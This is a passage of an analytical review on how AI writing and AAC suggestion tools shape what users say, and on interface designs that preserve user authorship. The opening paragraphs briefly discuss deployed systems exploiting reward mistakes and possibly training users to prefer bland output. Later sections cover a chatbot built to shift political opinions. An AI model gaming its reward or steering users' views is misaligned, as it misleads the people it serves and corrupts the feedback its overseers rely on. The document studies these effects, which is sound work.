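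Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get something done, because each attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report. The argument is good when users or the company can notice the failure. Programmers will notice an agent that asks questions instead of editing, but users who have gradually come to like bland suggestions won't see a problem to report.

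The clearest evidence of manipulation here comes from Williams's simulations. Results from GitHub and Cursor show that companies can train deployed systems to interrupt less and produce code that users keep more often. They also show that these systems sometimes exploit mistakes in the reward, but they don't show whether the training changed what users wanted. A programmer who had come to prefer the tool's style would accept more suggestions, keep more of the code and complain less, and all three would count as improvements.

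## Designs meant to keep the user the author

Designers can choose better training signals to stop a system from learning what users will put up with. They can also change how the user and the system interact, by stepping in before the user sees a proposal, when choosing which proposals to show, when the user decides, or afterwards. Most of these designs require more of the user. An extra click takes a programmer a second, but it can take someone who scans with a switch much longer.

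### Committing to a view first

*Reactive Writers* found that people writing with autocomplete often start judging suggestions before they have worked out their own ideas. One remedy is to have people settle their view before they see any suggestions. They might then resist suggestions that don't fit it, and the system would have a record of what they thought beforehand.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether doing a task unaided protects people from biased advice later. In their third experiment, 197 people sorted images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants could overrule it on every image with no extra effort.

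One group sorted 40 images alone and then 40 with advice. They got 7% of the 40/60 images wrong on their own and 37% wrong with the advice, so practicing alone first hadn't protected them. The other group had the advice first and also got 37% wrong, and they still got 33% wrong after the researchers switched the AI off. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

These people had practised the task, but they had not committed to an answer on each image before the AI commented on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested that stricter version, with an interface close to an accept/reject channel. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read testimony about three criminal cases and saw an AI's estimate of the defendant's guilt, which they could confirm or modify by choosing a high, medium or low probability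 of guilt. In the last case, the AI contradicted the testimony.

Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's estimate, 49 (66%) got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it after seeing the estimate. But when the first group then saw the wrong estimate and had to confirm or modify their answer, only 32 were still right, which was not reliably better than the other group at the same step. Ten endorsed the AI's answer and the other 32 chose "medium", so the advice mostly made people hedge. The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting advantage from judging first.

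How confident people are in their first answer also affects whether they keep it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already given an estimate ended up about halfway between it and the AI's, and closer to the AI's under time stress.

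Changing one's answer can be sensible when the AI may know better, as with a tissue sample, but the AI has no such advantage in judging whether a user wants to stay at a dinner for an hour. Still, these results suggest that a user's first answer is more useful as a record than as protection against the AI's influence. An aid could store that answer and point out any later sentence that differs from it.

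The evidence for having people write or think on their own before using AI is partly about how they feel. People in *Timing Matters* (2025) who thought of ideas alone before using a language model felt more autonomy and ownership than people who used it from the start. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) measured performance instead in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They had 393 people read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. Everyone could type freely, but some had a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all.

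People who began alone wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes but worse ones when they had ten. The average score was 3.80 for those who had the chatbot only in the first third and 2.75 for those who never had it. The scores mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents, so they don't show whose opinion an essay expressed. They do show that starting alone can lead to worse essays when time is short. Time is nearly always short for someone who writes two words a minute, since that person can write only 60 words in 30 minutes.

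A commitment therefore has to be small to be usable in conversation. Examples include the initials that SpeakFaster's users type and the short inputs in Valencia's study. People with ALS and other AAC users tested those systems, but all of them could also spell out a message. Vicente, Agudo and Zhi did not study AAC users.

### Choosing what goes on the list

A system that ranks sentences only by probability tends to suggest several with the same meaning, which can leave the user very little choice. For example, it might suggest replying to an invitation with "I'd love to come", "I'd be glad to come" or "Count me in". All three accept without conditions, so having three doesn't help a person who can stay only an hour. The system could offer more choice by grouping candidate sentences by meaning and showing the most likely one from each group.

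As the invitation example showed, choosing "I'd love to come" is much better evidence of what someone means when "I'll come, but only for an hour" is also on the screen. But users then have more to read, and sentences that differ in meaning probably take longer to compare than near-duplicates.

Designers can also vary how finished the suggestions are. *Ai.llude* (2024), a story-writing editor, offers one fluent continuation and one "intermediate suggestion" meant to encourage rewriting. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this idea. Its 47 participants wrote text more like the AI's after seeing a suggestion, mainly in an analytical task where the AI gave a complete answer. The effect was smaller in a creative task where the AI gave only a scaffold, though the tasks themselves may explain the difference. Unfinished suggestions suit people who use keyboards, but someone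 who spells by switch would have to rewrite them at a few words a minute.

A "none of these" option lets users indicate that no suggestion matches what they mean, but they may use it less often than they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice made people less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. The study involved answering factual questions rather than choosing messages, but a plausible suggested message could have a similar effect. Layout can add to the problem. If a scanning device steps through the options in order and "none of these" comes last, choosing it takes longer than accepting any of the suggestions.

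How the system responds to a refusal matters as much. Rob's helpers kept naming things to put on toast because they assumed he wanted toast. After "none of these", an aid should change its approach by opening the letter grid or asking a question, rather than showing three more sentences of the same kind.

A clarifying question can be much more informative than a proposed sentence. In the invitation example, proposing "I'd love to come" yielded only about 0.31 bits from a tolerant user. "Do you need to leave early?" would yield a full bit if the user answered accurately, because a yes would leave only the one-hour message, which had a probability of 50%. The user would also have less reason to give an answer that was only close enough, because the answer wouldn't be spoken.

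However, answering the question uses up a selection without telling the partner anything, and whoever chooses the question decides the subject. A user who wants to say "Ask my sister first" gets no help from being asked about leaving early. Questions also work only for details the user has already settled. The essay writer in Kim's example could not say what tone would be better until they had drafts to compare.

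### One reply, counted in selections

Suppose a woman who communicates with one switch is invited to dinner on Friday and wants to reply, "I'll come, but only for an hour". On her device, choosing a letter takes two selections (row, then column), and choosing an option from a list takes one. The device is hypothetical, and the counts below assume that it makes no errors and has no word prediction.

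| What she does | Selections | What her friend hears |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first sentence offered | 1 | "I'd love to come" |
| Picks her sentence from a varied list | 1 | What she meant |
| Finds it missing, selects "none of these", spells "hour", picks from a new list | 10 | What she meant |
| Commits first by spelling "hour", then picks from a list | 9 | What she meant |
| Spells the whole sentence | 62 | What she meant |

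If the varied list contains her sentence eight times in ten, that design takes an average of 2.8 selections, or 14 seconds at five seconds a selection. Committing first always takes nine selections, or 45 seconds.

The extra half-minute lets her spell a word of her own before she reads any suggestions. With the varied list, she reads "I'd love to come" first, and in the model about one in ten people who mean the one-hour message would still pick it. Once she has spelled "hour", the aid can leave out every sentence that doesn't mention an hour, though it would still need to tell "for an hour" from "in an hour".

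Choosing a type of reply first might give a user much of the same benefit with less effort. She could set up a few buttons in advance, such as "yes, but", "no, but" and "I have a question". Pressing "yes, but" takes one selection and rules out an unconditional yes. The aid could then list different conditions, such as a time limit or needing a lift home, and she would finish with a second selection if hers was listed. She would settle the main point before the details, as people do when they approve a coding agent's plan. This would need testing with people who use switches, because pressing the wrong button would hide the sentence they wanted.

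### Suggestions in the user's own style

Matching suggestions to a user's style requires no extra selections, which makes it attractive for people who communicate slowly. It also makes users feel more like the author of what they send, but that feeling is not always a reliable sign of how much they shaped the message.

In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) had 738 people write an email asking for a promotion. Some wrote unaided, and the rest got either self-assured or hesitant autocomplete, which they could ignore by typing. People with the self-assured autocomplete took 55% of their text from it, while those with the hesitant one took 45%. About 43% of the self-assured group felt strongly that the message was theirs, compared with about 55% of the hesitant group.

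Kadoma and colleagues assigned the styles at random rather than matching them to participants, but they also asked participants whether the assistant seemed made for people like them and sounded like them. In an exploratory analysis, they combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for how included participants felt. Among participants who were not men, going from no AI text to only AI text was associated with an estimated drop in felt agency of about 2.8 points at the lowest inclusion score and 0.1 at the highest.

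People may rightly feel in control when an assistant writes what they would have written, or a familiar style may stop them noticing how much they have handed over. The data can't separate these possibilities, because nobody recorded what participants had wanted to say.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested the effect of matching AI suggestions to the user's writing style. Its 176 participants wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that offered one short sentence whenever they asked. They could type freely throughout, and the order of the tasks varied. Half had supplied a writing sample, and GPT-4o used five features of it, such as tone and sentence structure, to guide its suggestions. Matching raised participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale and increased the share of AI text by about five percentage points.

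Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that accepting a well-matched suggestion feels like extending one's own expression. That is plausible, but the five features describe how someone writes, not what they think. For example, the assistant offered an applicant with a formal style the sentence "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", which suits the applicant's prose whether or not it is true of them.

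*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found the opposite effect on ownership. The AI in this study personalised its writing with passages that participants had highlighted while reading. These participants relied on the AI more than a comparison group did (reliance scores of 0.92 and 0.71), edited less, and rated their ownership lower (3.72 against 4.80). One difference is that Zhang's participants took only about 30% of their text from the AI. Personalisation may increase ownership when people still write most of the text, and reduce it when they have little left to do.

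Among AAC users, the evidence comes mainly from Weinberg, whose model learned from nearly 20,000 of his messages and still steered him towards work topics. Someone writing two words a minute would need about nine years to produce as much text as he did in seven months, so a short sample like Zhang's is more practical. *I, Robot?* also recommends letting users specify what the AI should build from, which would let them influence content as well as style.

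### Giving a reason for each decision

Another approach slows people down as they accept suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* tested this with students who had each written a proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited a made-up or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misread a possible result, or proposed a structure that didn't suit the genre. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason for each decision.

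Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only clicked. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% and 81%). Having to decide on each suggestion separately seems to make little difference by itself, since about 31% of the students who only clicked accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept everything at once.

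Writing a reason takes time and may make students suspect that something is wrong, so the benefit may not come from the reasoning itself. General suspicion probably doesn't explain it, though, because students would then have rejected more of the sound suggestions too.

The experiment measured whether students caught errors, but a suggestion can be free of errors and still not be what the user means. Some of the written reasons suggest that students also compared the suggestion with what they were trying to say. Eighteen students rejected the flawed theory only because it contradicted or was unrelated to their hypothesis, and hadn't noticed that the theory was false.

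Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds when they gave reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed. If only one in ten were, and people behaved the same way, giving reasons for 100 suggestions would take an extra 37 minutes and prevent two or three bad acceptances. For students revising an important proposal, the extra time could be worthwhile.

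Requiring a written reason would not work in conversation for someone who writes two words a minute, because a ten-word reason would take five minutes. A menu of ready-made reasons would be faster, but each reason would be another suggestion to accept or reject, and the user could choose "it's reasonable" with one click. An aid could instead ask the user to look again only when a sentence conflicts with something they have already entered.

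*AnchoredAI* (2025) changes what people decide on by attaching each AI comment to the exact words it concerns. Its users pasted in fewer words, changed less of the document and felt more in control than people who got help in a chat window, and their revisions were of similar quality. But users must make the changes themselves, which again favours people who can type.

### Why a warning worked in chatbot conversations

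A warning gives users something to read but doesn't require them to select anything. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, but a similar one worked in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two studies with 3,208 Americans in total, people stated their opinion on a political topic and then talked to a chatbot that tried to change it. They wrote their own messages rather than accepting or rejecting suggestions. Some first read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

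The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. It didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In the second study, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, and this helped no more than the general warning.

The wording may be part of the reason, since this warning told people to expect one-sided selection as well as mistakes. The autocomplete researchers modelled their messages on warnings in real AI products, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. But those messages also mentioned bias, so wording can't easily explain the whole difference.

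Orchinik and Rand's chatbot also argued against everyone who had a clear opinion, so a warned person could recognize its argument and discount it. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that with autocomplete, people in effect write the biased views themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, but it would explain why people who knew about the bias had little to argue against.

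The studies also asked for people's opinions at different times. Orchinik and Rand asked just before the conversation, while the autocomplete experiment that tested warnings asked weeks earlier. Stating an opinion just before the conversation can't explain the effect by itself, because people who got no warning did so too. It might still help a warning work by giving people a position to compare with the AI's arguments.

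An experiment could separate these explanations by giving chatbot and autocomplete users the same warning and asking a random half of each group for their opinion right before they start. If the warning helped autocomplete users only when they had just stated a view, that would be a good argument for pairing it with a request for the user's opinion. The warning's wording would also need testing with AAC users, who may have no quick way to add the other side when they notice that a suggestion is one-sided.

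### Logs and retraction

Software can record where every word came from. Ai.llude shows AI text in purple and logs enough to reconstruct a whole writing session. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) proposes highlighting generated text or showing users what proportion of the words they wrote. In Zhang's editor, a suggestion is grey until the writer accepts it, then turns black like the rest of the text, so only the log still records its origin.

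The proportion of words a user typed can be a badly misleading measure of authorship. If the woman with the dinner invitation spells "hour" and picks the rest, only one word in seven counts as hers, though that word determined what she said. If someone reads the suggestion "I'd love to come", rejects it and then types the same sentence, all of it counts as theirs. A more useful log would record the order of events, including what the user had entered before each suggestion appeared. Researchers could also compare the finished text with suggestions the user saw but didn't accept. Overreliance in Writing Tasks made a similar comparison and found that people's texts expressed more of the AI's attitudes to particular points when they had seen its suggestion.

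Logging requires no extra selections from the user, but reading a log takes time, and the record can be used against the user. Listeners already doubt that AAC users choose their own words, and a display reading "14% written by the user" would increase that doubt. *I, Robot?* argues that AAC users should control how a system collects data about them. They should also control who sees the log.

Retraction lets the user take back what they accepted. The 2022 study suggests a rewind function so that people don't have to delete generated text one character at a time. For speech, an AAC device could have a button that says "That isn't what I meant" and reopens the previous list.

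Asking the user to confirm every message adds 100 selections over 100 messages. If the user can instead retract mistakes, and ten messages are wrong, retracting them at two selections each adds 20. Neither figure includes the work of writing the right message. Retraction takes much less effort in everyday talk, but the partner has already heard the mistake, so confirmation makes more sense for consent to treatment or a message that sends money.

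Making selections easy to undo also gives the system better evidence. Nomon learns a user's timing by assuming they wanted any selection they didn't promptly undo. That assumption is reasonable when undoing is quick, but when it takes ten selections, people will leave small errors alone, and the system will learn from those errors as if they were correct.
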